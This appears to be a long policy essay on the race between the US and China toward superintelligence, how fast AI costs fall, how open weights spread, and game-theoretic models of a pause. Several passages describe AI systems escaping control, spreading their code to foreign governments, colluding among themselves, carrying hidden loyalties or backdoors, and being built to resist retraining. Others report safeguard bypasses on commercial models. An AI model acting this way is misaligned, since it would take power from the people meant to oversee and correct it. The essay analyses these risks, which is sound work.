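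The two governments have begun to talk. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail.

### Promising not to use the advantage

A leader could lower the risk of attack by convincing its rivals that it would leave them alone. Patell and Guest call this a strategy of restraint and examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival.

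A promise the leader makes today not to trample its rivals is hard to rely on, because it has to hold after the balance of power has changed. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain G by trampling a rival and lose K in reputation by breaking its promise. It will keep the promise only if K is greater than G. A decisive advantage could make G enormous, and it shrinks K because other countries can no longer punish the leader. The government may also change, or the same people may want more once they can have it.

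Spending money to show good intentions doesn't do much to reassure other countries. Money already spent doesn't change what the leader would gain by attacking, so an aggressive government would spend it too and wait to attack. Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that the leader can avoid by keeping its word. For example, the United States could put a large share of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could destroy the chips. The United States might still seize them by force, or be so rich by then that it didn't care about losing them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such an arrangement today.

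Another proposal is to build the promise into the AI. Developers already write specifications for how their models should behave, and these could require respect for other countries' sovereignty. Delaney goes further and suggests that the AI should refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and should block attempts to build a new AI without the same rule. But rivals would have to check that the rule worked, that nobody had trained it out of the model, and that no secret model lacked it. An AI that obeyed the rule could still invent something harmless-looking that soldiers later turned into a weapon. If the rule turned out to be a mistake, it would also be very hard to correct, because every later AI would have to preserve it.

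Some easier steps would help a little. Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, including one that uses no human soldiers, and could close the exceptions that let presidents keep covert operations secret from most of its members. The United States could also develop weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, although engineers don't yet know how to make such a limit reliable.

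None of these measures would reassure a country that was certain it would be dominated, but few governments will be certain. China's estimate of the danger is roughly the product of the probabilities that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use it against China. If China puts each at 50%, the danger is 12.5%. If credible American restraint halved the last probability, the danger would fall to about 6%, which could prevent a war if China would risk one over a 10% danger. But if China were already sure of the first two, the same restraint would reduce the danger only from 50% to 25%, and China might still attack. Restraint therefore works best if it begins early, while a decisive advantage still seems doubtful.

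The promise also has to last only until rivals catch up or the balance changes in some other way. If the fixed-target argument is right and the lead is short, the leader would have to restrain itself for perhaps a year or two, which is much easier to believe than a permanent promise.

### Judging who could stop whom

For each rival, an assessor should ask what it and the leader could do to each other's programmes, how soon, and what each would suffer in return. The assessor should consider deniable sabotage and open attack separately, because nuclear weapons deter open attack much better than sabotage. The assessment should also record what each government believes about superintelligence and its own chances of catching up, with evidence from its officials. It should not treat being first as the same thing as having a decisive advantage. The estimated chance of sabotage should rise if a rival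 loses access to the leader's weights, because a rival that had been content to wait then has the most reason to act.

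## From rival powers to every country and every person

If China got ASI a year after the United States, about 190 countries would still be without it. Most of the case for China catching up depends on its ability to spend billions on chips or on its spying operation, which is one of the world's largest. Portugal, Kenya and a person at home have neither advantage. They could train ASI themselves once that became cheap enough, download weights that someone else had published, or buy access from an owner abroad.

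### How fast the costs fall

The costs of running and training a model both fall, but running costs have fallen faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

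The price falls fastest just after a company first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. AI work that costs $1 million today would cost about $2.70 in five years at the average rate, or about $440 at the 4.7-fold rate.

These are prices for answering test questions. Newer models also write far more text for each job, and Zhu found in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Roodman and Bye's measure suits a fixed target better, because it tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches one set level of ability. But AI research consists of long tasks rather than test questions, so 13-fold is probably too fast a decline for the cost of an automated researcher.

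Training costs matter to anyone who can't get the weights. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability and assumed that ability depends on training like this:

C = k log F + b

Here C is the model's ability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k measures how much ability extra computation buys, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the old level of ability with fewer operations, by a factor of

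e^(Δb/k)

Ho and colleagues estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives a factor of about six. If the price of chips stayed the same, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost, after five years,

$1 billion ÷ 6⁵ = $1 billion ÷ 7,776 ≈ $129,000

The estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which give very different answers, so the plausible range for the yearly factor runs from 1 to 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold. A forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimates the yearly fall in the compute that later developers need to match a level others have already reached. Its median estimate is 16-fold, well below the figure in its title.

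| Yearly fall in training compute | Source of the figure | Cost of the run after five years | Years until it costs $100 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of Ho and colleagues' range | $1 billion | Never | Never |
| 3-fold | *Mechanisms to Verify* | $4.1 million | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | $129,000 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 16-fold | *Catch-up algorithmic progress* | $950 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

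Most governments could afford $100 million, and many people in rich countries could afford $10,000. On the central estimate, the cost would take about five years to fall from the first figure to the second. If it fell threefold a year, it would take more than eight. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait a little. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that chips improve about 1.3-fold a year, which would bring the $129,000 down to about $35,000.

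A run that produced ASI might cost much more than $1 billion at first. With costs falling six-fold a year, a run that started at $100 billion would reach any given price only about two and a half years later than one that started at $1 billion.

### What a cheap training run leaves out

The $129,000 pays for one final run by someone who already has the recipe, and finding the recipe costs far more. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A run of that size would take three months on 32,000 H100 chips and cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Some of the rest goes to serving customers, but experiments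 and failed attempts also cost far more than the final run.

An intelligence explosion also needs many AIs doing research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon run worldwide if they used cheap models. A private person could run a handful. If the speed of research rises in proportion to compute, someone with a hundred-thousandth of the leader's chips would need 100,000 years to repeat the leader's first year of research. Better methods would shorten that time enormously, but somebody else would have to invent most of them.

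The trigger capability therefore hardly matters for individuals. China might reach it and start its own intelligence explosion, but a person with a laptop could own a model above the trigger and still make no progress toward ASI. People at home will get ASI only if someone else finishes the work and either publishes the result or explains how to reproduce it.

The trend might not hold. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in large and small runs, but say they lack the data to test this. If many of the savings appear only in very large runs, small developers will get less than the sixfold saving. Automated research could make compute needs fall faster, but if the leader kept the new methods secret, its own needs would fall and other developers' might not.

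Even if the trend continues, it would only let other developers build what the leader had earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. If that growth continued for five years, a developer whose chips stayed the same would have 1/3,125 of the leader's compute for a run. Even with equally good methods, it could build only what the leader has today, which may be enough to cure a disease but not to defend against the leader.

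### When a developer publishes the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it, and the developer can't take the weights back. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, benefited from published weights when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as the work of an autonomous agent system from start to finish. SC Media reported that the company wanted AI to go through a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and first tried leading models through their providers' ordinary paid services.

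According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models refused because the analysis meant sending them real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish launching an attack from responding to one. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to its account quoted in The Stack. That also kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials inside the company.

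Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 a month earlier. CAISI (2026) judged it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. So Hugging Face could use a near-frontier model for a purpose that the leading developers' safeguards blocked, without asking anyone's permission. Attackers can do the same, and CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop ways to break into computers.

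Hugging Face has servers and engineers, which most people don't. Just holding Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes in memory takes 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Smaller open models fit on a home computer, and the best of those were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If the same held for ASI, individuals would have something like the first version about a year after the leader did, provided someone published it.

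A follower is more likely than the leader to openly release a model with the trigger capability. If a Chinese company got there first, its model would be worth more doing private research than as free advertising, and an open release would let American laboratories, which have about nine times China's compute by Parrack's estimate, run far more copies of it. If the company got there a year after the Americans, an open release would give them nothing they lacked, and it could take their customers and win friends abroad.

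The follower's government may forbid it from sharing its models abroad. In July, Chinese authorities discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later that month, Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026) reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Policy analysts cited in Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) thought the rules might soon change because models like GLM-5.2 were getting so close to the frontier.

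In a speech that same month, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for "security and controllability" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Some observers took his call for openness as settling the matter, but Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two. In October, Beijing surprised developers by proposing new export controls. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a commentary in the same Singapore newspaper, The Straits Times, interprets the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the releases, not a decision to do so.

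Companies will probably keep releasing open models while these are useful products that can't yet run an AI laboratory. As models get close to that ability, both companies and governments will have stronger reasons to stop the releases. But a ban would fail if even one such model were released.

### Why nuclear weapons did not reach everyone

The atomic bomb is an obvious test of whether a fixed target spreads. The physics was the same for everyone, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies, had its own bomb about four years after the United States. Since then Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have built bombs and kept them. Eight decades after the first bomb, nine states have nuclear weapons, but no individual does.

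The difficulty of making enriched uranium and plutonium stopped other countries from building nuclear weapons, and a country whose spies stole a design still needed the factories. Designing a bomb was easier than making the material. In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on making enriched uranium and plutonium, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took only about 4%.

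Most of the cost of developing AI is research, and the result is a file of model weights. A thief who copies the file gets the benefit of nearly all that spending and needs only enough chips to run the model.

| | Nuclear weapons | ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Does a fixed result need less of it over time? | Only slightly | Yes, perhaps sixfold less each year for training |
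| Making another one | Needs new material | Needs a copy of the file and chips to run it |
| Ease of hiding | Large plants are hard to hide | Large data centres are hard to hide, but small groups of chips are not |
| Reason to want it | Security and prestige | The same, plus nearly all paid work |
| International control | A treaty in force since 1970, with inspections | No comparable treaty |

The second row matters most. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. If the amount needed had fallen sixfold a year, as the compute needed to train an AI to a given level may be doing, just over three grams would have been enough after five years. No treaty could have kept so little uranium away from every government, let alone every criminal gang.

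But the supply of chips could limit the spread of ASI for a while, as the supply of uranium limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and running many copies of an ASI takes a lot of them. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore fairly good for the first years after ASI appears and gets worse as the compute needed for the same ability falls.

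Political choices also kept the number of nuclear powers down. Sweden ended a weapons programme, and South Africa built several bombs and then dismantled them. Germany, Japan and South Korea could probably have built their own but relied on American protection. The United States and the Soviet Union, despite their rivalry, worked together on the treaty to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Two rivals that both had ASI might also agree to keep it from everyone else, and they would have far better tools for finding secret programmes than inspectors had in 1970.

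Fewer countries would turn down ASI than nuclear weapons, though. Countries earn nothing from nuclear weapons in peacetime, but a government that gave up ASI would lose cheaper medicine, faster research and much of its future income. Most governments would want at least to use ASI, so an alliance that offered protection without access would probably not satisfy them.

### The middle powers

Britain, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union have money and skilled people but no AI industry to match the American or Chinese one. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, which left 10% for everyone else. Segal expects that if AI can rapidly improve itself and still needs huge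 amounts of power and chips, the middle powers will never catch up.

Even China struggles to match the largest American data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. As the arithmetic above suggests, a country starting with much less could still reach today's level cheaply in a few years, but it would remain behind the major military powers.

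An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, advises middle powers not to build their own frontier systems. It recommends that they help the United States stay ahead of China and, in return, insist on access on the same commercial terms as American companies. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them, so these countries could threaten to sell to China if the United States refused them access.

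The essay also suggests building data centres at home in return for guaranteed access, and investing in the AI companies once their shares are on sale. Access might be enough to keep these countries rich, because AI needs factories, skilled workers and suppliers to be of much use, and most of these are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies may also lower their prices.

Like export controls, the threat to withhold chips works best before an intelligence explosion starts, because the leader could complete a short one with chips it already owned. To address this, the essay proposes giving the allies kill switches to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. The essay acknowledges that the idea is for a much later stage, once the world understands what is at risk. An American government that felt sure of winning alone would have little reason to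 accept the kill switches.

If bargaining fails, the essay's fallback is an ASI that refuses to help its owner crush other countries, much like Delaney's proposal. That refusal would be reliable only if it survived every American attempt to retrain or replace the system, which would mean permanently giving the AI some of the government's power. The essay says this might seem insane to the United States.

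### The order of June 12

Foreign access to AI models can be fragile. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. The export control directive applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

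Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic said much weaker models could do the same. It trained a new filter anyway, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

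A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, after the government approved this on June 26. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos access for its international partners. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The government's stated worry was a specific weakness, and the cut-off lasted less than three weeks, so this shouldn't be read as a plan to keep advanced AI from allies. But the government based the cut-off on citizenship and made no exception for friendly countries. If it did this over a disputed flaw in a commercial product, it could certainly do the same with an ASI during a crisis. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and anyone who downloaded that model could keep it regardless of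 what Washington or Beijing decided next.

### Using a superintelligence and controlling one

Foreign customers lost Fable without having done anything wrong, because they had access to the model and no control over it. The arrangements a country might get for an ASI fall between those two:

| What the country has | Who could take it away | Who sets the rules for its use |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a foreign company | The company or its government, within hours | The company and its government |
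| A data centre at home running sealed foreign weights | The owner could stop updates, but the host could seize the building | The owner, with some bargaining by the host |
| A downloaded copy of the weights | Nobody, as long as the country keeps its chips | Mostly the country, within what training built into the model |
| Its own ability to train successors | A rival that sabotaged it or cut off its chips | The country |

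Accounts are enough for many purposes. A hospital in Nairobi could use an American ASI to diagnose patients without controlling it, and would lose that help only if the account closed. But a country that relied on an American ASI to defend its networks could not count on it in a dispute with the United States. Segal thinks AI companies could also cut off weaker states over smaller disputes, such as those about taxes or rules for online content.

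Downloaded weights are much safer to depend on, but they don't give the new owner complete control either. The owner can't easily check whether the developer trained the system to have a hidden loyalty or a weakness the developer could exploit. The copy also steadily becomes outdated. To improve it, a government would need chips, experiments and the system's own help, and would then be running a small version of the leader's programme.

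A government may not fully control an ASI even in its own country. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after they quarrelled over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, although the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran at the time. The American government could stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models in an afternoon, but it had trouble getting the company to accept the government's terms. A government and a company could therefore fight over an ASI's instructions, and foreign customers would have to accept whatever the winner decided.

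### Judging how far it would spread

An assessor should make separate estimates for a named middle power, a named poor country and a private person. For each, the assessor should state whether ASI would arrive through training, published weights or an account, when it would arrive, how it would compare with the leader's system at that date, and who could take it away. If an estimate relies on training, the assessor should explain where the methods and chips would come from. If it relies on published weights, the assessor should name a developer with a reason to publish and a government willing to allow it. The estimates are probably wrong if the private person gets ASI at the same time as the middle power, or if cancelling every foreign account would not change them.

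## What a world with several superintelligences would be like, and what can be done beforehand

Whether the spread of ASI would be good depends on how far it went. A single holder would have no rival to deter or stop it. Two governments with ASI could watch and deter each other, but ten thousand private owners could not.

### More than one attempt

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its goals match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large number survive, about a tenth will be aligned. People might also keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

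The comparison with small states is a little too optimistic, because small states can offer their allies ports, votes and soldiers, but it is unclear what people could offer a superintelligence that didn't already care about them.

The benefit also depends on how ASI spreads. If five countries develop it independently, each with a 10% chance of aligning its system, the chance that at least one system is aligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If four of them instead steal the first country's weights, which may be their quickest route to ASI, all five systems have the same faults and the chance stays at about 10%.

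Each additional attempt to build superintelligence adds to the danger if a single failure can ruin everyone. If five developers each have an independent 15% chance of losing control of their system, the chance that at least one does is 56%. Having several superintelligences is safer only if the well-behaved ones can contain the others, which depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

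### The dangers of a single holder

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. A government with reliable ASI might not need them. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, which was one reason he wanted the United States to build it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that an American monopoly could also give power to dictators inside the United States. Elections would protect Americans only as long as whoever controlled the ASI accepted the results.

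A sole holder would also have nobody to correct its mistakes. If its ASI had the wrong goals, no other system could resist it. If the ASI worked perfectly but the holder had cruel or foolish aims, the result could be almost as bad.

There are also serious arguments for ASI staying in one country. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States use part of it to work on safety, then negotiate worldwide rules from a position of strength. A sole holder could keep dangerous weapons from everyone else. ASI might also make goods so cheap that even a mostly selfish ruler would let everyone live well.

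But the leader could relax only after winning the race, and the pressure to cut corners comes before then. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would wait quietly, or that the Trump administration would make alignment a priority. People who depended on a generous ruler would have no remedy if the generosity stopped.

Some of the disagreement is about how risk adds up over time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if several superintelligences would fight persistently, a one-time gamble on a single system might be safer. To use made-up numbers, suppose the gamble has a 30% chance of disaster and no risk afterwards, while a world with several holders has a 1% chance of a catastrophic war each year. The total risk of war passes 30% after 36 years. But if the yearly risk halves every ten years, the total never exceeds about 14%. Assuming no risk after the gamble also favors the single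 system, since rivals inside the government could still fight over it. The case for several holders therefore depends on their relations improving enough to keep reducing the yearly risk.

### Two holders

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of whether a second holder would survive. Let L be the second system's lag behind the first, A the time the first needs to prepare and carry out a decisive attack, and D the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first system ends up alone if

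A < L + D

If the average lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the first system almost certainly wins. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, its chance of winning falls to about 0.3%. The length of the takeoff, which was central to Bostrom's comparison, doesn't affect these results, because in this model both systems take equally long to take off and neither can attack until it has finished.

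China is months behind the United States in AI. If an American ASI could prepare a decisive attack within weeks, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model predicts a single holder of ASI, whatever China's defences. But the model describes AI systems that act for themselves, and it assumes that a latecomer has no defence until its own takeoff is over. China already has nuclear weapons, which make conquest extremely risky, so two nuclear powers could plausibly both have ASI for a while.

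Computer security might then get better or worse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that defenders may gain it as investment grows. To see why, take a program with 100 flaws. Suppose the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently, and the defender repairs what it finds. The attacker can then use, on average,

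100 × p × (1 − p)

flaws. That is about 1 if p is 1%, 25 if p is 50%, and 0.1 if p is 99.9%. Two evenly matched superintelligences might therefore leave each other very little to attack. But if the defender finds only 90% of the flaws while the attacker finds 99.9%, about 10 remain. Defence works best between near-equals, so a capability gap is dangerous even when both sides have ASI.

The two governments might also disagree about who was stronger. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country can count its rival's planes and missiles but can't easily measure its rival's AI. Each side might expect to win a war, especially if one had secretly broken into the other's networks. Faster weapons would also leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and a government that feared losing its missiles might let AI decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly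 automated this decision.

Two governments with superintelligence would find it easier to negotiate than a larger group would, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help them monitor an arms agreement. But the governments might not keep control of their own systems, because each would be tempted to give its AI more freedom if the other's was reacting faster. If both lost control, the two powers would be the AI systems rather than the governments.

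An ASI that escaped human control could even spread to new holders. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaping ASI might send its code to foreign governments, along with instructions and a promise of world domination. Governments with little to lose would be most likely to accept.

### Three to ten holders

With more holders, weaker ones can unite against the strongest, which is probably the best protection against a single ruler. But more relationships can also go wrong. Two holders have one relationship, five have ten, and nine, the current number of nuclear states, have 36. A country that suffers a cyberattack has more suspects, so it may retaliate against the wrong one or not at all.

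Nine states have kept nuclear weapons without a nuclear war, which is somewhat reassuring. Rendall and colleagues find little reassurance in this record because they regard the eventual failure of nuclear deterrence as close to certain. ASI would also be harder to live with than nuclear weapons in one respect. Because it could improve itself, unlike a stored warhead, countries with ASI might have to watch for a sudden advance by any of the others.

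The pressure to cut safety work is also greater when there are several developers. Even if they all mean well, they will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may act first. Careful developers then have to choose between falling behind and lowering their standards. This matters mostly before and during an intelligence explosion, when a developer that spends a few weeks on testing might be overtaken. Countries would have less reason to hurry once the capabilities of all their systems had levelled off.

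### Very many holders

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that widespread AI hackers and virologists would make it much easier for rogue groups to cause a catastrophe. Even if nearly every owner of ASI were peaceful, the risk would grow with the number of owners. Suppose each owner has an independent 0.1% chance a year of using a weapon that could kill millions. With two owners, such an attack would happen about once in 500 years. With 200, at least one would happen in about 18% of years, and with 10,000, one would be almost certain in the first year.

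Deterrence also fails against someone who is anonymous or doesn't mind dying, and a government can't negotiate with ten thousand people separately.

If everyone had ASI, most people would probably use it for defence. That may be enough in computing, where one good repair can protect every copy of a program. Defence is harder in biology, because a defender has to detect a new virus, design a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them, while an attacker can release two viruses at once. Defenders would need air filters, protective equipment and factories in place beforehand.

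Governments would also have far more chips than any private owner, so their systems could look for signs of attacks before they happened. This would help, but it might require watching what everyone does with a computer. A state able to do that would have much of the power that people fear giving to a sole holder of superintelligence.

Selling access carries less risk than publishing weights, because a provider can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Millions of people could use ASI for medicine or engineering while only a few organisations controlled it. If cheap weapons of mass destruction turn out to be possible and hard to defend against, that arrangement is much safer than giving everyone a system they can modify. But it would leave most people dependent on those few organisations.

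### How several holders could become one

Small differences in growth rate can open a growing gap between countries that start out equal. Suppose two countries begin level, but one doubles the capability of its AI every ten months and the other every twelve. The first country's AI is twice as capable as the second's after five years and four times as capable after ten. The feedback in Sytsma's economic model could widen the gap faster. If both systems reached the same ceiling, the slower country would catch up, as long as the faster one had not interfered.

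A holder might also attack because it expected its advantage to disappear. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first system attacks as soon as it can because any later system might interfere with its plans. A government with decent motives might reason similarly if it believed the next holder would be reckless.

Power could become concentrated under a single authority without a war. Several countries might hand their systems to a joint authority to stop the competition, or two leading powers might disarm everyone else after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon. The more dangerous it became to have many holders of superintelligence, the more support such plans would get. If governments lost control, their AI systems might also reach an agreement among themselves that people had no say in.

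So the fixed-target argument could be right that more rival countries will reach ASI and still be misleading about the final outcome, because it doesn't show that they will all keep it.

### When self-interest favours stopping

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between two countries to test the common assumption that no agreement to stop developing ASI could last, because a country would be foolish to stop while a rival continued. In the game, each country either races or pauses. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its ASI, a risk it avoids if it wins after pausing.

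Four quantities determine what each country should do:

- Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled ASI to both countries, where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build ASI.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

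P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Racing against a country that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. If the leader pauses, the laggard does better to pause too when

C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

The leader's condition for pausing alongside a pausing laggard is the same with 1 − P in place of P, so it is easier to meet. If the laggard races, the leader should still pause when

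C > (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the values of C above which an agreement to pause would hold. The last column gives the higher values at which both would pause even without trusting each other.

| Situation | An agreement holds if C exceeds | Both pause without trust if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
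| Level rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, if both governments think an uncontrolled ASI would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good, neither gains by breaking an agreement to pause. But if either expects the other to race, it should race too. If they think an uncontrolled ASI would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, both race whatever they expect the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call the first situation Trust and the second Preemption.

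The problem changes when one side has a lead, as in the second row. A leader that puts C at 2 should pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and mainly wants to avoid a disaster. The laggard should race, since pausing would almost guarantee defeat. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. Persuading the laggard to pause therefore matters more than persuading the leader, and sharing the benefits of ASI would help by lowering W.

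A government that takes extinction seriously should put C well above any number in the table, so the model refutes the claim that stopping is always against a country's interest. The model is less convincing as a forecast, because it assumes that if both countries pause, one of them still gets ASI, with no risk. A real pause might leave both countries without ASI for decades, or end with a system that was only somewhat safer. Either outcome would make pausing less attractive than it is in the table.

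The race in the model also ends when one country gets ASI. If the losing country can still build ASI later, as the fixed-target argument implies, being first is worth less and countries have less reason to race. But the second development brings another risk of disaster. If each development carries a 15% risk, the combined risk is about 28%. Roussel and colleagues leave this case for later work, and expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain.

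The seven researchers think governments are coming to see the danger as greater, and cite polls, open letters and the safety institutes that countries set up from 2023. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Most of their evidence is about the opinions of the public and experts, whereas the model depends on how the US and Chinese governments judge the danger. On the day he met Xi in November 2026, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

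### Policies and what they assume about spread

| Policy | Assumption about spread | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Racing for a lead | The leader can secure its position before rivals follow | Theft, sabotage, a short lead or loss of control |
| Limiting proliferation | A few powers will get ASI, but they can keep it from others | One published model, or cheap training |
| Pacing | The leader can afford delays, or rivals will delay too | A rival that is close behind and doesn't wait |
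| Mutual moratorium | Inspectors can find anyone near the trigger capability | Small, hidden training runs |
| Keeping options open | Nobody knows yet how far ASI will spread | Waiting until the useful options have gone |

Racing to build ASI first requires more to go right than the other options do. The leader has to win, keep control of its ASI, and gain an advantage large enough to use before anyone catches up. If rivals are only months behind and can steal the result, racing leaves less time for safety work and gains the leader little.

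Even if the first few powers can't stop each other from building ASI, they may share an interest in limiting its proliferation to everyone else. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds in a series of game models that risks such as misuse and loss of control could give competitors a reason to cooperate on this. Limiting proliferation would work best while ASI still needed scarce chips, and it wouldn't protect anyone from the powers that already had ASI.

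Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something between racing and stopping in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants American law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and to let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they regulate.

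The wait would slow progress most when progress was fastest. If a new generation of AI takes six months, waiting 60 to 90 days makes that a third to a half longer. If a generation takes a week, a laboratory that could have produced 52 generations in a year would produce only about four or five. This seems desirable, because the rule would slow ordinary progress a little and an intelligence explosion a lot.

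Each wait would also shorten the leader's lead. An American company eight months ahead would use up its lead after three or four waits if a Chinese rival never waited and otherwise moved at the same pace. If the rival stole each new model during the wait, the lead would vanish sooner. Pacing by one country therefore depends on securing the laboratories first. It is also more likely to work if the American advantage in chips amounts to a lead of years, as Parrack thinks.

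A mutual moratorium avoids this problem if everyone obeys it, but enforcing it gets harder every year. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed sixfold a year, the limit must fall to about 5 × 10²³ after three years to stay as strict. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build ASI on widely available hardware. A moratorium therefore gains time, and its value depends on how people use that time.

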